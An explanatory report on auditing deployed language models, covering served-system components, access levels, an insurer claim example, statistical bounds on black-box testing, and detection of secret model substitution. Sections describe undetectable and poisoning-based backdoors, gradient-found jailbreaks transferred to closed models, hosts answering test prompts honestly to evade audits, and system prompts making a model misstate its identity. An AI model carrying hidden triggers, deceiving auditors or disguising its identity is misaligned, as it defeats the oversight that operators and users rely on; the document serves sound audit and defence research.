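# Auditing deployed AI models: control of weights and serving systems, and what control costs in capability

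## What it takes to audit a model in service

A large language model continues text. It takes in a passage as a string of tokens (words or fragments of words), scores every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the string and repeats the process. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and sell access to them over the internet, so an insurer can send in a document and a question and get an answer back. A model that another company runs in this way is called a hosted model. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that others can download them and run the model on their own machines.

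*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI audit as a structured evaluation of how well a model and the methods behind it meet some stated standard. A model in service is hard to evaluate this way because the answer under review may be months old, somebody has already acted on it, and the system that produced it includes much more than the model.

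### The parts of a served system

The weights are the learned numbers that, with the architecture, determine what a model computes. The serving stack is the hardware and software that turn weights into answers. The served system is the weights and serving stack together, as they answered a given request. The term also appears in *the name is not the model*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about two routes to one advertised model that behaved very differently. Changing any part of a served system can change an answer.

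Further training changes a model's weights, and a correction aimed at one kind of question can also change the answers to others. Customers may not notice the change, because the model name they call is often an alias that the host points at whichever version it currently recommends. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026).

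Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each number. Fewer bits mean coarser rounding, and when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, rounding decides between them. That choice then affects every later token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes tests of models with random token selection turned off, across twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. According to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9% in a common 16-bit format, and answer length varied by up to 9,000 tokens.

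The inference code determines the order in which the machine adds numbers. This order can change the result because computers round after each addition. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces much of the everyday variation in hosted answers to this effect. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of addition. Batch size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. An organisation that runs the usual software on its own hardware gets the same effect from its own traffic.

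Sampling settings govern the choice of token. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

so a low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the top token, and a higher one gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. Hosts also set how long a model reasons before it replies. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default for its programming tool Claude Code from high effort to medium, and it went back in April after users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* relates.

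The system prompt is the standing instruction placed before the user's text, and a small edit to it can affect tasks unrelated to the edit's purpose. The same post describes a line that told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more, and reports that scores on one evaluation fell by 3%. Some prompts change without anyone editing them. The template for Meta's Llama 3.2 models inserts the current date. Cooper and colleagues found that test runs that straddled midnight showed differences of up to 37.6% in how often prompts diverged between machines, where there would otherwise have been none.

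Filters are separate classifiers that read the request or the answer and can block it, so a shift in a filter's threshold can turn an answer into a refusal. A filter can also fail when nobody has changed it. Some filters work on embeddings, the numbers a model uses to represent text. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues report in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that a shift of about one degree in the embeddings cut a filter's score for distinguishing safe and unsafe text from 85% to 50%, which is chance level. They worry that updating the model could cause such a shift.

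The router decides which model or machine takes a request. Customers of Anthropic's service can turn on a fallback, so that when a filter declines a request, another Claude model answers it. Later turns of the conversation can then go straight to that second model for about an hour. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the response includes the name of the model that answered, but this helps only customers who save that field. Inspect, the evaluation software of Britain's AI Security Institute, saves it automatically, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

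Finally, memory is whatever the system carries from one turn or session to the next, and losing some of it changes the information available to the model. In March 2026, Anthropic shipped a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn of certain sessions. The assistant seemed forgetful and repetitive to users, although its weights had not changed. A more radical case is a model that keeps learning while it serves users, which leaves no fixed version to audit. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, discusses this case.

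Most of these parts lie outside the weights, which matters for rules as well as engineering. Abraham and Bucknall observe that current governance frameworks concentrate on the model itself, while many of the changes users encounter occur in prompts, filters and routing.

### Behaviour, state and access

An auditor can examine a system's behaviour or its state. To audit behaviour, the auditor sends inputs and compares the outputs with a standard. For example, an insurer worried that its assistant treats some postcodes worse than others can submit a thousand claims that differ only in the postcode and count the rejections for each postcode. An audit of state establishes what was happening inside the served system during a particular request. Model state means the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes a text), the cached context and any stored memory.

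Operators rarely need to store activations, because they can recompute them. Activations depend on the weights, the exact sequence of tokens and the arithmetic. An operator who has the weights and has saved the whole transcript can therefore run the model over the request and answer together and read the activations at each token, to within rounding error. The operator doesn't need to reproduce the random sampling, because the transcript already records which tokens were sampled.

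Replay is the fuller exercise, in which an auditor reruns a past request on the same served system to reproduce the answer and inspect the state behind it. Many services accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but Abraham and Bucknall distinguish this from replay. A seed reduces variation within one fixed version but does not keep that version in service.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is also output, not the model's internal state. Customers using a hosted model may get only part of it. Anthropic offers a summary and warns in its documentation that a filter can block requests to reproduce the reasoning in the answer.

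How much an auditor can learn about a model depends on their access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets them read or change weights and activations, which allows fine-tuning (further training, for instance to bring out dormant abilities) and interpretability work (the study of a model's internal mechanisms). Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, code, documents, logs or staff. Casper and colleagues also describe grey-box access, where the auditor sees some internal information such as token probabilities, and "de facto white-box" access, where the auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights.

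These kinds of access can't be ranked on a single scale. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it but may know almost nothing about its training data, while an inspector who reads a developer's files may never use the model itself.

Writers on auditing disagree about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and *Hair-Trigger Alignment* adds that it cannot guarantee good behaviour after an update. But *Computation, not weight access* (2026) describes a language model with a calculator that completed a routine audit of clinical prediction networks by querying them, without needing the model file. That result covers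 only clinical prediction networks, though, and a few lines of code did as well once a person knew what kind of problem to look for.

An auditor with only black-box access to a served system cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it, so when an answer changes, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the filter or the model changed.

### Four arrangements

Who has which kind of access depends mostly on where the model runs and under what agreement. There are four main arrangements.

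| | Hosted model | Closed model in the customer's environment | Self-hosted open-weight model | Developer's model with embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can fix the version | Host; the customer can at most name a version while the host offers it | Customer, within the licence | Customer | Developer |
| Who can record | Customer records its own text and the labels that come back; host can record the rest | Customer records traffic and settings; vendor decides about internals | Customer | Developer; assessors as far as the agreement allows |
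| Who can replay | Host | Customer, on the package it kept | Customer, if it kept the serving stack too | Developer, or assessors on the developer's machines |
| Who can inspect state | Host | Vendor, unless it unlocks the package | Customer | Developer and assessors |
| Who can change it | Host; customer changes its own prompt and any settings on offer | Vendor changes the weights; customer changes what surrounds them | Customer | Developer |

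A customer using a hosted model has black-box access, and sometimes less control than that term suggests. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) describes one such case, in which the researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 through an account login in November 2026. They could call the model only by its alias, could not set the sampling, and could see the length of its reasoning but not the text. They therefore limit their results to the model as Anthropic served it on the day they used it. Customers who use a programming interface often have more control. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers and found that five document a way to specify a fixed version.

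But when a host names the version it is serving, the customer has only the host's claim to rely on. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviews the public documentation of thirteen providers and finds none that links a published safety evaluation all the way to the system in service. A host can also alter answers deliberately. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with covert limits on its use for AI research, then withdrew the policy after developers and researchers objected, as Goldman reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). The programmer Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic. A customer testing from outside would have been unlikely to detect such a rare intervention.

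Hosts could close some of this gap without giving up their weights. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that a host publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its model and keep about a kilobyte of data per token for later checks. Hosts could also use attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about which code and weights are loaded on a machine. Either method would have to cover more than the weights because, as *the name is not the model* points out, a fingerprint of the weights alone would miss a difference in the prompt or the routing.

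Running a closed model inside the customer's own environment gives the customer partial control. The vendor delivers the model as a package, perhaps with encrypted weights, and the customer runs it on machines it controls. (Calling a hosted model through one's usual cloud supplier does not count, since the supplier still runs it.) If the vendor has no remote update channel, the version stays the same until the customer installs another. The customer can log every request and rerun it. If the package is sealed, however, the customer has only black-box access to a fixed version, which helps a great deal in auditing the model's behaviour but hardly at all in auditing its internal state.

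An organisation that hosts an open-weight model itself can do everything in the table, but only if it keeps more than the weights. Cooper and colleagues ran identical weights, prompts and software on three generations of Nvidia chip. They found that a leading method for making outputs agree still left small numerical differences between the chips, usually too small to change a token. An operator that replaces its hardware before an answer is investigated has therefore changed the system that produced it, if only slightly.

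In the last arrangement, outside evaluators called embedded assessors work inside the developer's systems under an agreement. This is closest to what Casper and colleagues classify as de facto white-box access. Assessors may also get documents and talk with staff, which downloading a model does not provide. The terms of the agreement determine what they may see and publish. The customer that relies on the model gets no access of its own, but it does gain a reason to trust or distrust the developer.

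### A rejected claim

Suppose an insurer uses an assistant built on a language model to decide small claims. In March a householder claims for water damage, and the assistant rejects the claim. The stated reason is that the leak was gradual and the policy covers only sudden leaks. The householder complains, and in June an ombudsman wants to know what produced the answer.

If the model is hosted, the insurer can hand over whatever it saved: the claim file as sent, its own system prompt, the answer and the model name returned with it. It can also resend the request, but only to the system as it runs in June. If that system approves the claim, the cause may be random variation in the output, a busy server, a new filter or new weights, and *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) explains why testing from outside cannot, in general, tell these causes apart. A second rejection is mildly reassuring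 but still leaves open what happened in March.

The model may no longer be available when an auditor wants to test it. Anthropic retired its model Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service Bedrock listed it until 10 September, as Abraham and Bucknall note. An insurer that had used the model through Anthropic in March would have found it gone by June, but one that had used it through Bedrock could still have called it. Hosts publish dates for retirement. Anthropic, for example, promises on its *Claude Fable 5* page not to retire that model before 9 June 2027, a year after release. An insurer that can receive complaints years after a decision would want longer than that. The host may well have kept the old weights and its own logs, and could then replay the request, but the insurer has to ask and has no right to an answer unless its contract provides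 one.

If the insurer runs a closed model on its own machines, it can restart the package it used in March. It can submit the claim a hundred times to see whether the rejection was typical, then remove the plumber's note about old staining and repeat the test. If rejections drop from ninety in a hundred to five, the ombudsman has good evidence that the note drove the decision, and that evidence comes from the same system that made it. But neither the insurer nor the ombudsman can examine the model's internal workings unless the vendor unlocks the package.

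The self-hosting insurer can do all of that and can also run the model over the saved transcript and read the activations. It could look for a trace of the postcode in them, suppress it, and see whether the decision changes. But it may not be able to interpret what it finds, since activations are numbers without explanations. Small omissions in the record will also weaken the audit. If the prompt template inserts the date, a replay in June contains June's date unless somebody sets it back to March, and the answer to a question about a gradual leak may well depend on dates.

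Assessors embedded at the developer might already know that the March version applied policy exclusions too broadly. If they had the insurer's transcript, the preserved weights and permission, they could rerun the claim and examine the model's internals, perhaps with better tools than the insurer has. Without those three things, they can tell the ombudsman about the model's general behavior but not whether it affected the householder's claim.

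In every scenario, the insurer depends on its own logs. An insurer that ran an open-weight model but saved no transcripts is less able to answer the ombudsman than one that used a hosted model and saved everything.

### Two senses of control, and their price

People who want a "controllable" model may mean either operator control or steerability. Operator control is an organisation's ability to hold fixed, inspect, record, change and switch off the served system it relies on. Steerability is how reliably prompts, training or changes to activations can move a model's behaviour to a chosen target. A customer may have hardly any operator control over a hosted model that follows instructions very well, while an insurer with complete operator control may find that its model keeps ignoring instructions about exclusions.

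An organisation that insists on operator control can use only models it can hold itself. If the most capable models are available only as hosted services, it gives up some capability. How much depends on the work, and it gives up nothing on tasks that the host's filters would block. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* describes a company that had to abandon hosted models to read the logs of its own security breach, and Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that harmless security work can trigger its filters.

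The capability lost to steerability is the difference in a single model's performance before and after someone constrains it. In one small case, Anthropic's instruction to be brief, meant to cut verbosity, made the tool worse at programming. Making a model readable can also reduce its capability, if developers have to train it or build it differently so that auditors can follow what happens inside. An organisation can lose capability twice, first by choosing a weaker model because it can hold the weights, and then by weakening that model further to make it obedient or legible.

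## What theory says each kind of access can prove

An organisation that accepts a less capable model in order to hold its weights should get audit evidence in return. That evidence depends on operator control, meaning control of the weights and serving system. Following instructions well does not make a model easier to inspect.

### The case against black-box audits

In a 2024 paper, Casper and colleagues make five claims, some much stronger than others, about what auditors lose when they can only send queries.

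They write that, in general, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system unless the auditor adds assumptions. This is hard to dispute, since a model that has answered a million questions well may answer the next one badly. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses tend to miss unusual failures such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and backdoors (planted flaws that a secret trigger sets off).

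They also argue that an auditor cannot use queries to tell a system's components apart, such as the filter and the model behind it. A host could ease this problem by labelling each answer with the component that produced it, but the auditor would have to trust the label.

The case that black-box results can mislead is more mixed. An assistant might reject claims at equal rates across postcodes in a simple test and still rely on the postcode in its reasoning. A developer who knows the test can also tune the model to pass it without fixing the flaw. But this second problem comes from predictable tests, so an auditor could reduce it by keeping the questions secret.

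Outside access is also weak for explaining decisions. An auditor changes the input and watches the output, but Casper and colleagues cite studies in which such methods failed to identify real causes. They also cite evidence that models' own accounts of their reasoning tend to be unfaithful. Repeated runs on a fixed system, as with the plumber's note, do show whether a detail changes the decision, but not how it does so.

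Finally, they claim that an outside tester who finds a bad answer can give the developer little except that answer to help repair the model, and that training on such examples may leave the cause untouched. In work they cite, further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. This matters to whoever repairs the model, who is not the customer when the model is hosted.

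With white-box access, an auditor can use the weights to compute gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use them to search for inputs that produce bad outputs. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by starting with gradient searches on open models and then transferring the results to the closed ones. This is good evidence that white-box search is powerful, but it also means that outsiders can get some of the benefit without the closed model's weights.

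An auditor can also look for evidence that a model lacks some piece of information. For example, an auditor may worry that a model flatters its users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether a user has said they are conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to that fact. This is stronger evidence than a list of fair answers. However, Casper and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to scale a thorough analysis of a model's mechanisms, so this advantage is still partly hypothetical.

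Some questions can't be answered from a model's weights. Researchers found child-abuse material in widely used training datasets by examining the datasets, which requires outside-the-box access. The trained model also reveals little about what its developers intended, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that much of US law considers intent when it assigns blame.

### The dominance argument

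In general, the best possible audit by someone who holds the whole served system is at least as good as the best possible audit by an outside tester. The holder can send the system any query the outsider could, and the answers will follow the same distribution, so the holder can run every test the outsider can and draw the same conclusions. The holder can also read activations, change weights and replay old requests, and can ignore this extra access if it turns out to be useless.

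*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* applies this reasoning to access to a trained model. Anyone with the weights can calculate the token probabilities, so weight access is "strictly stronger" than access to probabilities, which is stronger than seeing outputs alone. When access to training data and training procedures is also considered, the paper concludes that no form of access is uniformly better than the others. An auditor cannot recover the data or the procedure from the weights, and neither alone determines the weights.

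The argument requires access to the whole served system, and the weights are only part of it. For example, an insurer might use an open-weight model through a host and also download a copy. However long it examines the copy, it won't learn what the host's filter blocks, what system prompt the host adds or where the router sends difficult requests. A customer with only an ordinary account can observe the combined effect of all three but can't examine the weights, so neither kind of access provides everything the other does.

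The argument also compares the best possible audits, but real auditors have limited money, data and skill. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the effects of such limits. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks, and varied each probe's size, its number of queries and how many of the target model's layers it could read.

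One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, much like the insurer's postcode test. Larger probes cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from outputs, so the auditor mostly needs enough of them. Another task was to catch a developer who reported the model's response to a different input. Probes given only the final prediction did no better than chance, however many queries or parameters they had.

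The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models. Goyal and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each layer added after that raised it by 0.01 or less. A probe given that one layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, while a probe given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90.

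When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of lie that were missing from the training data, the average score with full access and maximum data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions, probes did best when they used only token probabilities. They got somewhat worse as the researchers added hidden layers, probably because the extra numbers let the probes fit peculiarities of the lies they had trained on.

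This doesn't strictly refute the dominance argument, because the auditor could have ignored the hidden layers. But an auditor whose examples all came from one kind of lie had no way of knowing to ignore them, so the extra access did harm in practice. A better method than the one in the experiment might get more from the same access. The experiment's probes also only read layers and could not search by gradient or retrain the model.

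### How much a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a fault appears in a fraction $p$ of requests, and an auditor runs $n$ independent tests on requests of the same kind. Each test misses the fault with probability $1-p$, so all of them miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

A fault that affects one request in a thousand has a 37% chance of escaping 1,000 tests and a 5% chance of escaping 3,000. An auditor who finds no failures can use the same calculation to put an upper bound on the fault rate. After 3,000 tests with no failures, solving $(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05$ gives a bound of about 0.1% at 95% confidence, meaning that if the true rate were any higher, all 3,000 tests would pass less than 5% of the time. For $n$ tests with no failures, the bound is approximately $3/n$.

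A rate of 0.1% may not be good enough. At that rate, an insurer could pass 3,000 tests without a failure and still make 200 faulty decisions among the 200,000 claims it decides each year.

Rare faults take many tests to find. An auditor needs about $\ln(1/\eta)/p$ tests to keep the chance of missing a fault to $\eta$, where $p$ is the probability that a single test triggers it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives this bound and several harder ones. Anthropic estimated that its covert limits on Claude Fable 5 affected about 0.03% of traffic. A customer whose requests resembled that traffic would have needed about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of encountering the limits at least once, and would still have had to recognise them. The limits targeted AI research, so a laboratory in that field would have encountered them much sooner.

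As the Fable case suggests, $p$ belongs to a particular mix of requests. An insurer that tests its assistant on summer claims will see hardly any frozen pipes, and then in January it will see them every day. Srivastava treats this case by giving a fault one rate in testing, $\varepsilon$, and another in use, $\delta$. If $L$ is the extra harm when the fault occurs, on a scale from 0 to 1, then any estimate of the risk in use that relies on $n$ random tests can be wrong on average by at least

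$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

Suppose the fault affects one test case in 100,000 but one real claim in five, and each occurrence does the maximum harm. After 3,000 tests, the auditor will almost certainly have seen nothing wrong, whether the failure rate in use is zero or 20%. The auditor's estimate must therefore be off by nearly five percentage points on average in at least one of those two cases. This bound assumes the worst case, in which the faulty model behaves exactly like a sound one until the trigger appears.

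Srivastava, in a single-author preprint, also calculates how many samples would be enough for a white-box auditor who can read the trigger from the model's internals. If the reading is perfect, the formula gives about 39,000 samples for an error of five points at 95% confidence. But the comparison with black-box testing is uneven, because only the white-box auditor is allowed to sample real traffic. If the black-box auditor had the same traffic and a way to score the answers, about 740 cases would be enough for the same precision, by the standard inequality in Srivastava's proof. In this model, access to the traffic helps an auditor more than access to the weights, and an organisation that logs its own requests has the traffic whether or not it has the weights.

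An auditor who holds the weights is free of the host's limits on the number of queries and can use gradients to search for a fault instead of relying on random tests to find it. Random testing still takes the same number of queries to support the same conclusion.

### Secret substitution as a hypothesis test

A host that advertises one model could answer some requests with a cheaper one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, set this out as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the host's answers follow the advertised model's distribution, $P$, for every prompt. The alternative is that for some prompts they don't. If the host sends a random share $r$ of requests to another model with distribution $Q$, the customer receives answers from the mixture

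$$(1-r)P + rQ$$

This differs from $P$ by $r(Q-P)$, so the evidence of substitution shrinks in proportion to $r$.

The effect of partial substitution on the number of queries needed depends on how much the two models' outputs overlap. If the advertised model opens half its answers with a certain phrase and the substitute opens 60% that way, full substitution moves the rate from 50% to 60%, but 10% substitution moves it only to 51%. The random error in a measured rate shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so the auditor needs a hundred times as many answers to detect a difference one-tenth as large. In general, the number grows roughly as $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the fraction of answers that come from the substitute.

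The auditor needs far fewer queries if the substitute produces text that the advertised model never would. One such answer is then enough to detect the substitution, so the number of queries grows roughly as $1/r$. The table gives the number of queries needed for a 95% chance of detection. The middle column is for a test that raises false alarms 5% of the time, and it assumes that the auditor knows the honest rate exactly.

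| Share of requests substituted | Queries needed, 50% against 60% phrase | Queries needed, substitute always gives itself away |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 270 | 1 |
| 10% | about 27,000 | 29 |
| 1% | about 2.7 million | 299 |

Most real pairs fall between the two columns. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask a service for random numbers and count "tells", answers that would be unusual for the advertised model. They find that with enough tells, the number of answers needed grows roughly as $1/r$. A model and a more coarsely rounded copy of itself are much harder to separate. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell such pairs apart by their text, accuracy was about 50%, compared with about 98% for unrelated models in earlier work. They also tried a standard test of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. When the rounded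 copy supplied only a fifth of the answers, the test flagged the host about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest host.

With enough queries, an auditor can detect a small shift despite the noise, but may not be able to tell what caused it. In the example, 10% substitution shifts a rate by one percentage point, and a different chip or batch size might shift it as far. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore defines an honest host as one whose answers match some legitimate way of running the model, because comparing them with a single reference copy would make ordinary engineering choices look like fraud. This definition is fairer to hosts, but it also means that a small substitution can go undetected if its effects fall within the permitted differences, however many queries the auditor sends.

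The customer needs a trustworthy sample of $P$ as well. Anyone with enough hardware can produce one for an open-weight model, so the weights are useful even to a customer who never serves the model on their own machines. For a closed model, the sample has to come from the developer or a host the customer already trusts. A customer without a trustworthy sample can detect a change by comparing this month's answers with last month's, but can't establish that either set came from the advertised model.

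A host might also recognise test prompts and answer those honestly, making $r$ zero in the audit but leaving it unchanged elsewhere. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore calls for test prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Cai and colleagues consider hardware attestation more promising than any test of outputs, provided hosts agree to offer it.

A well-designed test that finds nothing does not prove that the host is honest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares the null hypothesis to a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that the host complies, the auditor has to prove a violation, and the host gains by disclosing as little as possible. If the auditor presumes that the host does not comply, the host has to produce evidence that it does. For substitution, the host would then have to show that $r$ is below an agreed limit,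 since no finite sample can show that it is exactly zero.

### Flaws that nobody can feasibly find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give certain kinds of model a backdoor that no feasible computation can detect, even with the complete weights and training data.

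The theorem assumes a malicious trainer who controls the random numbers used in training. It also assumes that the detector runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Certain mathematical problems must also be as hard as cryptographers believe, which nobody has proved. These problems concern lattices in one version of the theorem and hidden patterns in networks in the other. The white-box result covers only two simple families of classifier, random Fourier feature models and networks with one hidden layer of random units. A separate result covers any classifier, but only against detectors limited to querying the model.

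The white-box proof rules out a general guarantee that someone with the weights can find any planted flaw in any model. It does not cover today's language models, which have many layers and weights that are trained throughout. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training methods allow flaws to be hidden the same way.

A recent single-author preprint, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), narrows the threat from one common method of attack, in which the attacker plants a flaw purely through the labels on training examples. The attack fails unless the model can learn, in training, the rule that separates trigger inputs from harmless ones. If it can, a defender with white-box access and as many labelled examples as the attacker could repeat the training and learn the rule too. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.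 The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was hard.

This result gives an auditor limited reassurance, because the defender in Kaneko's proof already has examples of the trigger, while an auditor who doesn't yet suspect a flaw has none. The proof concerns working out a trigger rule, not noticing that a flaw exists. It also leaves out attackers who edit the weights directly or, as Goldwasser and colleagues assume, tamper with the randomness of training.

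An insurer that downloads an open-weight model no longer has to trust a host, but it still has to trust whoever trained the model. It can take some precautions without first finding a flaw. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to inputs can neutralise some backdoors, provided the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes an input. They also show that some backdoors survive further training. The theorem doesn't cover a malicious trainer's messages and access logs, so an investigator who can read them might discover a flaw that no analysis of the weights would reveal.

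## Measurements of hosted models from outside

Customers can test a hosted model without the host's help, and researchers have done so since at least 2023. The researchers had black-box access, sometimes with a few token probabilities, and no operator control over the systems they tested.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time, by giving both versions the same questions at a low temperature. In one task, the models had to work out step by step whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half of the numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

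Most of GPT-4's fall in accuracy seems to come from its no longer writing out its steps, rather than from a decline in its arithmetic. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to four in June, which left no room for working. In June it called 99.7% of the numbers composite, and since half of them were, that alone gives a score of about 50%. When the researchers left out the request for steps, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, which would be a loss of steerability. Whatever the cause, customers whose software relied on those answers got less accurate results.

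This is weaker evidence of silent change than it may appear, because OpenAI had dated both versions and the researchers compared one with the other. They did not test whether a single dated version stays the same. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) notes that both versions of GPT-3.5 have since gone out of service, so nobody can now examine them further.

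### Testing an endpoint against published weights

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) used a firmer standard of comparison, the published weights of Meta's Llama models. Many companies host these models, so the researchers could test whether each company's endpoint (the address a customer's software calls) behaves like the model Meta published.

The auditor's main set of prompts is 25 Wikipedia snippets in five languages, each with an instruction to continue the paragraph. The auditor runs the published weights and collects an average of ten continuations per prompt, then requests the same number from the endpoint with the same settings. Each continuation stops after 50 tokens.

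The next step needs a kernel, which is a function that scores how alike two texts are. Gao and colleagues line up two continuations of the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token. If $p$ and $p'$ are continuations from the published weights, $q$ and $q'$ are continuations from the endpoint, and $k$ is the kernel, the distance between the two sources is

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q,q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)]$$

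MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. The first two terms measure how similar answers from the same source are to each other, and the third measures how similar answers from different sources are. Suppose every answer is "yes" or "no", and the published weights give "yes" half the time while the endpoint gives it 90% of the time. Two answers from the weights match with probability 0.5, two from the endpoint with probability 0.82, and one from each with probability 0.5. The distance is then 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.32. If the endpoint also gave "yes" half the time, the distance would be zero.

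Samples vary, so the measured distance is almost never zero. To learn how large it gets by chance, the auditor draws two batches of samples from the published weights, computes the distance between them, and repeats this 1,000 times. An endpoint fails if its distance is larger than nearly all of these 1,000 distances.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, by rounding the weights or adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words). With ten continuations per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also detected further training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This suggests that a change aimed at one kind of task tends to affect a model's output on others.

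"Model Equality Testing" (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) audited 31 endpoints in summer 2024, run by nine companies and serving four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. An endpoint failed only if its outputs differed from those of the published weights at both full and 16-bit precision, since hosts commonly use either. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity failed on all four models, Amazon on three of its four, Groq on two, and Fireworks and Replicate on one each. Azure, Deepinfra, Together and Anyscale had no failures. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and says that no host saw the results before publication.

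Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Perplexity may still have been serving the right model, but at a lower temperature than the customer had requested. That would make its answers less varied, and its sample answers do look less varied than those from the published weights, with several opening in almost the same words. A large distance may also matter little for the customer's work. Gao and colleagues found that distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on a set of programming problems.

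Passing the test is weak evidence that a host serves the published weights unaltered. Hosts often return plain text without marking the tokens, so the tests of real endpoints compared characters instead, which makes changes harder to detect. In simulations with the same restriction, the test always detected a copy of Llama 3.1 8B rounded to 4 bits, but it detected an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, barely more often than it would flag an honest host. Some of the 20 endpoints that passed may have been serving 8-bit copies. Together passed throughout, yet it was one of only two hosts that disclosed changes of this kind at the time, and the change it disclosed was coarser rounding.

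Test results also depend on the choice of prompts. Amazon's endpoint for the smallest Llama 3 model passed on Wikipedia text and programming problems but failed on general instructions. An insurer that uses a hosted Llama model to sort claims would therefore learn more by running the test on claims than by reading someone else's result.

### Substitutions that escape detection

The companies in that survey had no particular reason to expect a test, but Cai and colleagues consider a host that expects one and wants to serve something cheaper. Their statistical tests failed to detect rounded copies and partial substitutions. They also tried several simpler checks, but a determined host could evade most of them.

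One check is to ask the model what it is. In tests, models could usually name their family or developer, but they answered questions about their size or rounding correctly less than 5% of the time. A host can also use a system prompt to make the model claim another identity, and this usually worked in the tests.

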